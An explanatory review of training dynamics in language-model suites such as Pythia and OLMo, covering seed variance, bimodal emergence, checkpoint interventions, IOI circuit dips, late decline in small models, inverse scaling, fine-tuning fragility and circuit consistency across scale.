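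### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the fifty runs, both at 410M, finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only two with loss spikes. If EleutherAI had released one of them as its only 410M model, researchers would have seen a dip at that size and might have looked for an explanation in the architecture.

If spikes were equally likely at every size, the chance that both would fall among the ten 410M runs would be about 4%. Two spikes are only weak evidence that larger models are less stable, but the pattern is consistent with Pythia-1B, the next size up, where EleutherAI had to abandon its first number format after a spike.

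To find early signs of trouble, van der Wal and colleagues sorted checkpoints into five states according to statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. All runs except the two outliers passed through the states in order. The outliers left this sequence well before their accuracy fell. The sequence of states explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410M runs, but this is a fit to only ten runs, two of which were extreme. At 160M, where no run failed, the same method explained 3%. Useful predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a bad run that late saves little computing time.

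The training steps at which runs changed state are more directly relevant to claims about onset. Their standard deviation across seeds was at most 1,600 steps in the 160M model, but over 20,000 steps for the first three changes in the 410M model, even without the outliers. The spread across seeds at one model size can therefore be a poor guide to the spread at the next.

No PolyPythias model has more than 410 million parameters. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate checkpoints are not public. The main obstacle to repeating large runs is computing time. Based on figures from Biderman and colleagues, nine more runs of Pythia-12B would take about 650,000 hours on A100 processors, more than the whole original project took. The results on term frequency above 2.8 billion parameters and the country comparisons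 in OLMo 2 therefore still come from one main run per size.

### When runs split into two groups

An average over seeds is easy to interpret if the runs cluster around it. But for some abilities the runs form two clusters, one of networks that learned the skill and one of networks that didn't, with few in between. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that many sudden jumps in ability as networks get larger come from this split, with size gradually changing the probability that a run learns the skill.

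One study trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each of many widths and depths. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

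The average over all runs is

average = q × s + (1 − q) × f

where q is the share of runs that learn the skill, s is their average score, and f is the average score of the rest. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, and that q rises steadily across five sizes.

| Size | Runs that learn the skill | Average accuracy | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
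| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, although no single network scores 36%. The median jumps between sizes 3 and 4, although nothing special happens there. A team that trains one network per size has a 58% chance of seeing a single jump that lasts, and the jump can come at any size from 2 to 5. The team has a 39% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure at some larger size. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because networks with different numbers of weights still start from unrelated weights.

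An average can also change abruptly if q changes quickly. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions and tested whether they followed English grammar or the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. They varied the share of training sentences whose structure encourages the grammatical rule. When this share reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, even though some runs still scored zero.

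Two sets of runs can have the same average score but very different individual results. With 90% of such sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero. If seven in ten six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest zero, their average would also have been 70%.

The groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the test answers, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain them. This adds a third position to the dispute over emergent abilities, that a single run can really jump, as Wei, Tay and colleagues held, but the size at which it jumps need not be special. Zhao and colleagues do find a minimum size in some cases. Successful addition first appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes.

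On another task, continuing a count beyond the lengths seen in training, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among successful runs, average accuracy rose throughout. The overall average could still fall because width also changed how often training succeeded.

The evidence for larger language models is less direct. To avoid repeated pretraining, the team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the whole network further on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. With 10% exam questions, the 80 versions of the 0.5B model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B versions all scored around 25% or higher. On general training loss, the 0.5B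 versions formed a single smooth group, so loss did not show which ones had learned the format. However, these networks shared most of their pretraining, and the skill that divided them was mainly answering in the required format.

PolyPythias used full training runs and, apart from the two failures, mostly found one group per size. The results are compatible, since a benchmark that averages over many skills can hide a split in one of them. Ten runs may also be too few to reveal a split. If one run in ten learns a skill, all ten will lack it about 35% of the time. A good next test would be to evaluate the ten 410M runs on the 53 simple tasks of Liu and colleagues and look for skills that only some seeds acquire. Until then, the failure of OLMo 2 7B to learn country comparisons could mean that such a model learns them rarely rather than never.

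### Observation and intervention

More seeds make an observation more reliable, but they don't show what caused it. If two things develop together in all ten runs, one may cause the other, or both may depend on something that every run shares. For example, the learning rate stops rising at the same step in every Pythia run of a given size, so new seeds don't vary it. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest comparing changes in the weights with the formation of circuits, but warn that early changes may vary too little across seeds to be informative. They suggest intervening in training instead.

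Researchers often intervene on a checkpoint by removing a head or copying in weights from later in training. This tests what a component does in that network but doesn't show why training produced it. Dahiya and Blondin, for instance, trace the early IOI error to heads that copy the repeated name before another head has learned to suppress it. They say that explaining why copying comes first would require changing the data or the training itself.

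To test the effect of one change, a researcher can load a checkpoint, continue training on the same batches with that change, and compare the result with the original run, which serves as the control. Both networks have the same history up to the restart, so differences in starting weights and earlier data can't explain any difference between them.

Restarting training exactly from a checkpoint requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of recent gradients for every weight, and these influence the size and direction of the next steps. EleutherAI has these optimizer states but does not host them publicly, so researchers have to request them. Researchers who restart without them also need to restart a copy in the same way on unchanged text, to separate the effect of the new data from that of resetting the optimizer.

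### Changing the pronouns

Biderman and colleagues restarted training from earlier checkpoints to test whether the pronouns in the training text affect a model's gender bias. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7%) for the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models trained on the deduplicated Pile, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They also did this for the last 63 billion tokens (21%) of the 1.4B model's training.

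They measured bias with two benchmarks, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. For WinoBias, they gave the model a sentence with two occupations, such as one in which a mover asks a librarian where to find some books, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, and its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence.

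On WinoBias, the altered text lowered the score at all four sizes, and both versions of the 1.4B model scored lower than the original. The 6.9B model went from a preference for stereotypical pronouns to a preference against them. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias on this test. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell little, so the lower bias scores were not simply the result of worse text prediction.

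Since the batches were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that late changes in pronouns can shift both scores. The trend with size is less certain. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more because they learn more complex relations between occupations and pronouns, but they restarted only one run per size. Van der Wal and colleagues later found large differences between seeds on several bias tests and attributed them to the tests' poor reliability.

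A general shift towards feminine pronouns could also lower a model's WinoBias score. If "her" is the stereotypical answer to half the questions, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5, the same as an unbiased one. The shift could therefore explain a fall to 0.5, but not a score clearly below it. Reporting scores separately for occupations associated with men and with women would show how much of the change comes from this shift.

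The experiment's late timing limits what it can show about where the bias came from. During the last 7% of training, Pythia's learning rate is 10 to 11% of its peak, so the altered text could change the model only through small updates. The longer version started at about 19% of the peak rate, so it had both more altered text and larger updates. In PolyPythias, a strong preference for words such as "man" appeared much earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn gender agreement. Testing what produces that preference would require changing the text before or during those steps.

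### Filling the gaps between checkpoints

A rerun can also keep the same recipe and save more checkpoints. Chan and colleagues did this for the start of OLMo 2 1B. Dahiya and Blondin retrained Pythia-160M because the released checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, were too sparse to follow its early IOI error. According to their model card, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026), they saved the network every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000, and every 200 after that, stopping at step 10,000. Those 10,000 steps are 7% of a full run and would take about 70 A100-hours at Pythia's original speed.

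The rerun used the same architecture and the deduplicated Pile, but a different seed. Its IOI accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, while the lowest accuracy among the official model's checkpoints was at step 2,000. The two runs probably reached their minimums at different times. The official model's true minimum may have fallen between two checkpoints, but its accuracy was already recovering by step 3,000, so a minimum as late as step 2,850 is unlikely.

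The two models also differed internally. In the official model, 21 of the 144 heads passed the first test for heads that push the model towards the wrong name, compared with 12 in the rerun. Replacing the output of the heads selected in the end improved the average logit difference in both models, but by 0.80 in the official model and only 0.18 in the rerun.

A rerun may not follow the original even if their losses are similar. From step 2,000 onwards, the rerun's loss on held-out text stayed within 0.056 of the official model's, but at step 1,000 the gap was 0.287. The official 160M model's loss fell by 0.59 over the next thousand steps, so this gap is equivalent to several hundred steps of training. The runs differed most in the early period that the extra checkpoints were meant to show in more detail.

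The dense rerun can show how quickly and in what order changes happen within that run, and it adds evidence from another seed. It cannot date an event in the official run to within 50 steps. To do that, a researcher would have to restart the official model from the checkpoint before the gap, with its optimizer state and original batches, and save checkpoints more often. If the restarted network's weights nearly match those of the next released checkpoint at the same step, the new checkpoints in between are a reliable record of the original run.

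## When an effect vanishes or reverses

Dating an effect's onset doesn't show that the effect lasts. As training continues or models get larger, an effect can weaken, disappear or turn into its opposite. Four patterns recur in model suites:

- transient effect: the effect appears, peaks, and is gone by the end of training;
- inverse scaling: at the same point in training, larger models score lower than smaller ones;
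- fall and recovery: the score drops for a while, as training continues or as models grow, and then rises again;
- late decline in small models: every size improves for most of training, then the small models get worse while the large ones keep improving.

One set of measurements can fit two of these descriptions. Early Pythia checkpoints prefer the wrong name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. This preference is a transient effect, but the same measurements also show accuracy falling and then recovering.

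### Before calling an effect gone

A score near its maximum can hide an effect. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head in each of three fully trained Pythia models with its average, so that the head no longer responded to the prompt. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell by 2.66 in the 160M, 1.76 in the 410M and 1.59 in the 1B. Accuracy afterwards was 78%, 90% and 99%. The head contributes a good deal to the logit difference in the 1B, but accuracy barely shows this because the other heads still put the right name first almost every time.

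Changing the prompt format can make an ability seem to vanish when the model has only stopped answering in the expected form. This happened with some of the small Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues trained. Rewording the test is an easy way to check whether a drop in accuracy depends on the wording. With new names and sentence templates, Pythia-160M's lowest IOI accuracy was 34.2% instead of 31.7%, so its drop doesn't depend on particular sentences.

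The way checkpoints are matched across model sizes can also make an effect seem to vanish. Pythia-1B has its lowest IOI accuracy at step 1,000, while the 160M and 410M models have theirs at step 2,000. A researcher who compared the models at only one step could see one at its lowest point and another already recovering, and conclude that the dip disappears with size. Comparing the whole curves avoids this mistake.

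### A wrong answer that comes and goes

Dahiya and Blondin compared only the logits of the two names in each IOI prompt, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In all three models, accuracy starts near 50%, falls well below it during training, and ends close to 100%. At step 2,000, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. Their average ranks in the vocabulary were about 15th and 29th. On average, the wrong name was therefore more likely than the correct one, but both had low probabilities.

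Over the same period, the 160M model's loss on a sample of the Pile fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Du and colleagues describe the score on an emergent ability as staying at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, and then only rising. This simple version of the loss account does not fit the model's IOI accuracy, which dropped below chance and recovered while the loss kept falling. IOI accuracy could still depend on loss alone, but it would have to fall and then rise as the loss decreases.

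Dahiya and Blondin looked for the source of the error one prompt word at a time. At each word, they replaced the network's activations in a few middle layers with random numbers of the same overall size and measured the change in the logit difference. A positive change means that the replacement helped the model.

| Word disturbed in Pythia-160M | Change at step 2,000 | Change at the end of training |
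|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| The name that occurs once | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The word after the first mention | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Only the effect of the second mention changes sign. A gentler replacement there, using activations from a prompt with a different name, such as Alice, in that position, gave almost the same result, +0.95 at step 2,000 and −4.12 at the end. Since random numbers and "Alice" had nearly equal effects, the effect comes from the information that the replacement removed. At step 2,000 that information pushes the model towards the wrong name, and by the end of training the right answer depends on it. The experiment can't show what the information is, because it replaces everything the network has computed at that word.

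The first part of the explanation is a group of copying heads, which raise the logit of a name that occurred earlier. Dahiya and Blondin chose these heads using one set of prompts and tested them on another by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name. The logit difference improved by 0.80 in the official 160M, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B. To check that the heads copy, they changed only the heads' input at the first mention, from one name to another, and the heads' output shifted towards the new name in every model.

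At their lowest points, the three models have average logit differences of −0.75, −0.70 and −0.54. If the test prompts start from similar values, removing the copying cancels the whole error in the 160M model but less than half of it in the 410M model. Copying is therefore a cause of the wrong preference at every size, but other parts of the larger models also contribute.

The second part is a suppressing head, which lowers the logit of the repeated name in the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin picked the suppressing head whose removal did the most damage at the end of training and traced it back to the point of lowest accuracy. At that point, the head in the 160M model gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. A thousand steps later, it gave 85%, and accuracy was recovering.

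Finally, they copied the head's weights from the end of training into the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention at that step | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same at the end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Accuracy at the lowest point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
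| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the total improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

The last row compares the gain from the transplant with the gain from all the remaining training. Transplanting one head's later weights is enough to reverse the average preference at each size. This is good evidence that the early model lacked suppression and that the rest of the network could already use it. It doesn't prove that the original runs recovered because of this head, since the finished models still mostly answer correctly without it.

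The detailed account covers only these three sizes. At 6.9B and 12B, disturbing the second mention also helped early (+0.84 and +0.43) and hurt later (−4.12 and −3.96), but Dahiya and Blondin did not trace the heads responsible. At 70M and 1.4B, they tested only the first feed-forward block. In two Stanford GPT-2 runs, information about the repetition likewise harmed the answer at step 1,500 and helped at the end, though the two runs ended with different suppressing heads. The early effect in OLMo-1B is in the same direction but tiny (+0.04).

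A similar sign change occurs on a task about years, in which the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. The 410M model was already slightly better than chance on this task at the early checkpoint, so a component's effect can change sign without a dip in accuracy. These results make it likely that components often hurt performance early in training and help later, but they don't show that the same circuit is responsible in every case.

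### Late decline in small models

The IOI dip ends within the first few thousand steps. Small Pythia models also get worse much later and don't recover. Their LAMBADA scores fell in the last third of training, and van der Wal and colleagues found drops in average accuracy at every size they retrained except 410M.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) use the term "saturation" for a decline in performance late in training. On 50,000 tokens of the Pile, they found that loss rose late in training in every Pythia model up to 410M parameters. The 160M model's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.5 to 33.4. They also fitted a scaling law to the models with 410M parameters or more. The smaller models' final checkpoints fell short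 of the law's predictions by 8% on average, and their best checkpoints by about 4%.

Their explanation is the softmax bottleneck, a mismatch between a narrow hidden layer and a large vocabulary:

1. For each context, the last hidden layer produces a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width. The output table turns this list into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Imagine a grid of these logits, with one row per context. Every row is a weighted sum of the same d columns of the output table, so the grid contains at most d independent patterns. This number is its rank.
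3. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which raises the rank to at most d + 1.
4. If the true log probabilities of English have a higher rank than that, no choice of weights can reproduce them exactly.

Pythia-70M has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. To estimate how many dimensions language needs, Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each four-token sequence in several corpora. They could halve the error in approximating these counts with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

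They also froze several larger models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top. Perplexity got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Pythia-160M's width is below that threshold and Pythia-410M's, at 1,024, is slightly above it, so the threshold roughly matches the model size at which the late decline stops appearing. Pythia-410M is a borderline case, because its loss rose late in training but its benchmark accuracy did not fall.

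The output table changes at about the time of the decline. At first its independent directions become more equal in strength. Then a few abruptly dominate, and the last layer's activations for different tokens start to point in nearly the same direction. In Pythia, this last-layer collapse affects only models with 160M parameters or fewer.

However, the limit on rank does not change during training, so it can explain why a narrow model stops improving but not why it gets worse. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) examines how a narrow model learns rather than what it can represent. During training, an error signal called the gradient passes back from the V logits through the output table to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99% of the gradient's size is lost in this step in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

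To test whether this matters, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same internal layers, but the rank of the output layer ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss after 700 million tokens, 16 times faster. They also trained a 106M network with a width of 576 on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. Some setting of the weights can solve this task perfectly at any vocabulary size. With 131,072 symbols, the network failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried, although each symbol occurred about 300 times.

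This is strong evidence that a narrow output layer slows learning. It doesn't explain a late decline, because OLMo 2 1B loses a nearly constant share of the gradient throughout training.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used a 14M OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that the attention and feed-forward parts ran in sequence instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rises near the end of training while the effective rank of its output table drops sharply. The OLMo-style model showed neither change. Another 14M run, with 8 billion tokens and a much smaller batch, ended with a low effective rank but no rise in loss.

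Neither a narrow layer nor a low effective rank is therefore enough to cause the late decline. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel arrangement but have not isolated it. Retraining Pythia-14M in EleutherAI's code with a sequential arrangement, over several seeds, would settle whether that is the cause. Until another suite shows the same decline, it's safer to treat it as a property of small Pythia models than of small models in general.

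The last layer also collapses early in training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) measured how similar the last layer's activations are for different tokens in Pythia models of 14M, 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B parameters. Average cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Godey and colleagues found low similarity in the finished larger models, so the collapse is temporary at those sizes. In the smallest models it apparently ends and then returns late in training, though the two studies used different texts.

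### Tasks on which larger models do worse

In the late decline, small models do badly and large ones do well. Inverse scaling is the opposite case. It can also develop during training, as Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found by testing the eight original Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints between 4 and 300 billion tokens. They used 12 multiple-choice tests on which other researchers had already found that larger models do worse. They fitted

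accuracy = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens. A negative b₃ means that accuracy falls more steeply during training in larger models. The table gives t-values, each of which is an estimate divided by its uncertainty.

| Test | What the model should do | Size (b₁) | Tokens (b₂) | Interaction (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several right answers | Prefer true statements to common misconceptions | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 |
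| TruthfulQA, one right answer | The same | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word, as instructed | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern, as instructed | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a text without fixing its mistakes | +5.1 | +5.6 | −1.9 |

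On the first five tests, larger models scored lower. Scores also fell with more training, and fell faster in larger models. Memo Trap suggests that this happens because models get better at predicting ordinary text. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", a model that has learned more quotations gives a higher probability to "fonder", which is the wrong answer.

The t-values overstate certainty because the regression treats 64 checkpoints as independent, although they come from only eight runs. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tests with known inverse scaling, so their results don't show how common it is. On two of the other tests, only the 12B declined during training. One of them is Resisting Correction, where the 12B had been among the best models. The regression values for this test are positive for size and tokens because a straight-line fit over all sizes can't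 capture a reversal that occurs only in the largest.

The trend can reverse again, in either direction, beyond the range of a suite. According to Michaelov and Bergen, McKenzie and colleagues tracked Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters over 400 billion training tokens. Three tests that showed no clear trend in Pythia began to show inverse scaling in the 13B and 52B models.

Larger models also sometimes recover where smaller ones don't, as happened with the OPT models on some tokens and in the counting task of Zhao and colleagues. Scores that fall up to 12 billion parameters therefore don't establish that a still larger model will do worse.

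### Longer training and worse fine-tuning

Unlike the declines described so far, which are visible right after pretraining, some appear only after fine-tuning, a further stage of training on text for a particular purpose. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task, and they averaged results over three runs.

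Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It was also about 2% worse on standard benchmarks such as ARC, roughly level with the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of its pretraining had brought no lasting benefit for this use. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the term is strong for losses of 2 or 3%.

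The decline in OLMo-1B begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but OLMo-7B showed no decline after 3 trillion. Larger models may be immune, but the comparison again depends on whether models are matched by total tokens or by tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's decline begins at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-7B had seen only about 430. It would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

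The proposed explanation is that longer training makes a network more sensitive to changes in its weights. The perplexity after fine-tuning is the perplexity before it plus the damage that fine-tuning does. If more pretraining lowers the perplexity before fine-tuning by 0.2 but raises the damage from 1.0 to 1.5, the perplexity after fine-tuning is 0.3 higher.

This can't be tested cleanly on the OLMo checkpoints, because the learning rate falls during the run and so differs between them. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. When they added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining, and the perplexity of the noised models first fell and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the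 same pattern, while choosing the best rate for each model removed the decline on some tasks but not others.

They also proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. If the noise in each weight has variance γ² and the layers have width d, then learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

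(2dγ² − σ)σ

This is positive when σ is below 2dγ². Learning strong features helps despite the noise, but the weak ones learned late in training add more sensitivity than benefit. Real networks are not linear, so the proof shows only that the effect is possible without unusual data.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes catastrophic overtraining, not the number of tokens alone. A lower rate lets training settle in regions where the loss changes steeply as the weights move, a property called sharpness. In theory, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η keeps sharpness near 2/η, so halving the rate allows twice the sharpness. Nobody has proved this for the more complicated optimizers used to train language models.

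The useful evidence comes from Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which kept a constant learning rate for most of training. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. The amount of ability SmolLM3 lost through fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues estimate sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions change, which is very close to how Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity. The two groups therefore largely agree that the network becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, but they disagree about the cause.

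Neither set of results is conclusive. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, the learning rate always ended at zero, so its final value can't explain why longer runs were more fragile. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, which could explain it. A better experiment would hold the learning rate constant for a different length of time in each run, then decay it over the same number of steps in all of them.

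Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports some of the missing interventions. In 60M models, a training method that directly penalizes sharpness delayed the decline. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays also gave a better balance between learning the new task and forgetting the old text, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the usual schedules with one that never lowers the learning rate, and the models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning. Schedule and sharpness clearly matter, but extra tokens may still have a separate effect.

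In a model suite, a mid-run checkpoint may degrade less during fine-tuning than the final one simply because the learning rate was still high when it was saved. Researchers who fine-tune checkpoints to study how a model changes during pretraining should first train each one further while lowering the learning rate to the same final value.

### What a partial view would have suggested

A researcher with only the final checkpoints, or with every checkpoint of only one size, would have drawn a different conclusion in each case.

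| Case | From final checkpoints of all sizes | From all checkpoints of one size |
|---|---|---|
| IOI in Pythia | Repetition always helps the model find the right name | From the 160M: the dip may be a weakness of small models |
| Late decline in Pythia | Small models were never any better, so extra size brings a larger gain than it really does | From the 70M: long training harms language models. From the 12B: it doesn't |
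| Inverse scaling on TruthfulQA | Larger models are less truthful, whatever their training | From the 12B: more training lowers the score, with no sign that size matters |
| Fine-tuning OLMo | Fine-tuning costs the 1B some ability, and an earlier checkpoint would have been no better | From the 7B: longer pretraining is safe. From the 1B: it does harm beyond 2.5 trillion tokens |

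## When the behaviour stays and the mechanism changes

Effects that vanish or reverse leave a trace in a model's scores. A mechanism can also change while the scores stay the same, and then researchers have to look inside the networks to notice. Two models can agree at three levels:

- answers: they respond to the same prompts in the same way;
- algorithm: they reach the answer through the same steps;
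- division of labour: the same kinds of part do the same share of the work.

Two programs that sort a list give the same answers even if they use different methods. Even if they use the same method, one may run on a single processor while the other spreads the work over four. Unplugging one processor would stop the first program but might only slow the second.

Across a model suite, a behaviour can stay the same while the mechanism behind it changes. The indirect object identification (IOI) task in Pythia is the clearest case.

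| Level | Test | Result for IOI in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Compare accuracy on the same prompts | At least 99% at all six sizes from 410M to 12B |
| Algorithm | Disturb what one group of heads sends to the next | The same main steps from 160M to 2.8B |
| Division of labour | Remove an equal contribution from each model | The 410M makes up for all of it, the 12B for about a quarter |

Heads in networks of different sizes have no one-to-one match, so researchers who compare the division of labour group heads by what they do.

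### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four simple tasks through Pythia's training.

| Task | Example prompt | Score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 70 |
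| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Probability of endings above 32 minus probability of the rest | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of those that don't | 200 |

They measured these scores in models from 70M to 12B. The models tended to finish with about the same score on each task, except for the 70M, which never learned IOI. They searched for circuits only in models up to 2.8B because the search takes a lot of compute, so the evidence for the 6.9B and 12B models is only about behaviour.

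To find a circuit, the team treated each network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge carries the output of one node to a later one. The search had four steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.
2. Estimate from gradients how much the score would change if a single edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. The method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), does this for all edges at once.
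3. Keep the edges with the largest estimated effects and give all the others their corrupted values.
4. Find the smallest set of edges that still achieves at least 80% of the full model's performance, looking at sets of up to 5% of all edges.

If the full model's logit for the right name is 4 higher than for the wrong name, for example, the difference in the circuit must be at least 3.2. Researchers call a circuit that passes such a test faithful. Disturbing the edges one at a time would be more accurate but too slow for so many checkpoints.

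Name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens across model sizes, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Tigges and colleagues conclude that such components emerge at similar token counts regardless of model size.

The range of 2 to 8 billion tokens is too wide to show that token count matters more than loss, and it contains only three Pythia checkpoints. By the loss formula used earlier, Pythia-2.8B needs about 1 billion tokens to reach the loss that the 160M model has after 4 billion, which is also a fourfold difference. The learning curves are more informative. If IOI depended on loss alone, the largest models should learn it first, but the models from 410M to 2.8B learned it fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the pace of the 160M. The two largest models also have the lowest learning rates,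 which may have slowed them.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function late in training, just as a head in another layer took it up. Performance on the tasks did not drop.

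Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They traced the IOI circuit in the fully trained 160M model and found the same three steps as in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and copying the other name. In the 160M model, induction heads do the first step, and copy-suppression heads contribute to the last by making names that have already appeared less likely to be predicted.

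For each step, they disturbed the heads known to perform it and divided the effect by the effect of disturbing every head that could influence the step. If the known heads account for 1.2 logits out of 2, the step scores 60%. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, the scores stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. Most were above 50%, and the last step scored above 70%. The larger models also use duplicate-token heads in the first step, which the 160M model does not use.

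This is good evidence that the main steps persist while the heads change, but the models may do more than the known steps. When a step scores 60%, unclassified heads account for the other 40% of the effect on that step, and their contribution could differ between model sizes. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### When a different circuit is a different mechanism

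Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more heads share the same role in larger models.

At least part of the trend has a simpler explanation. Across the same six models, nominal size and the total number of heads have a correlation of 0.90, so a circuit that took up a fixed share of every network would also grow with size. Plotting circuit size as a share of all nodes would show whether that share changes with model size.

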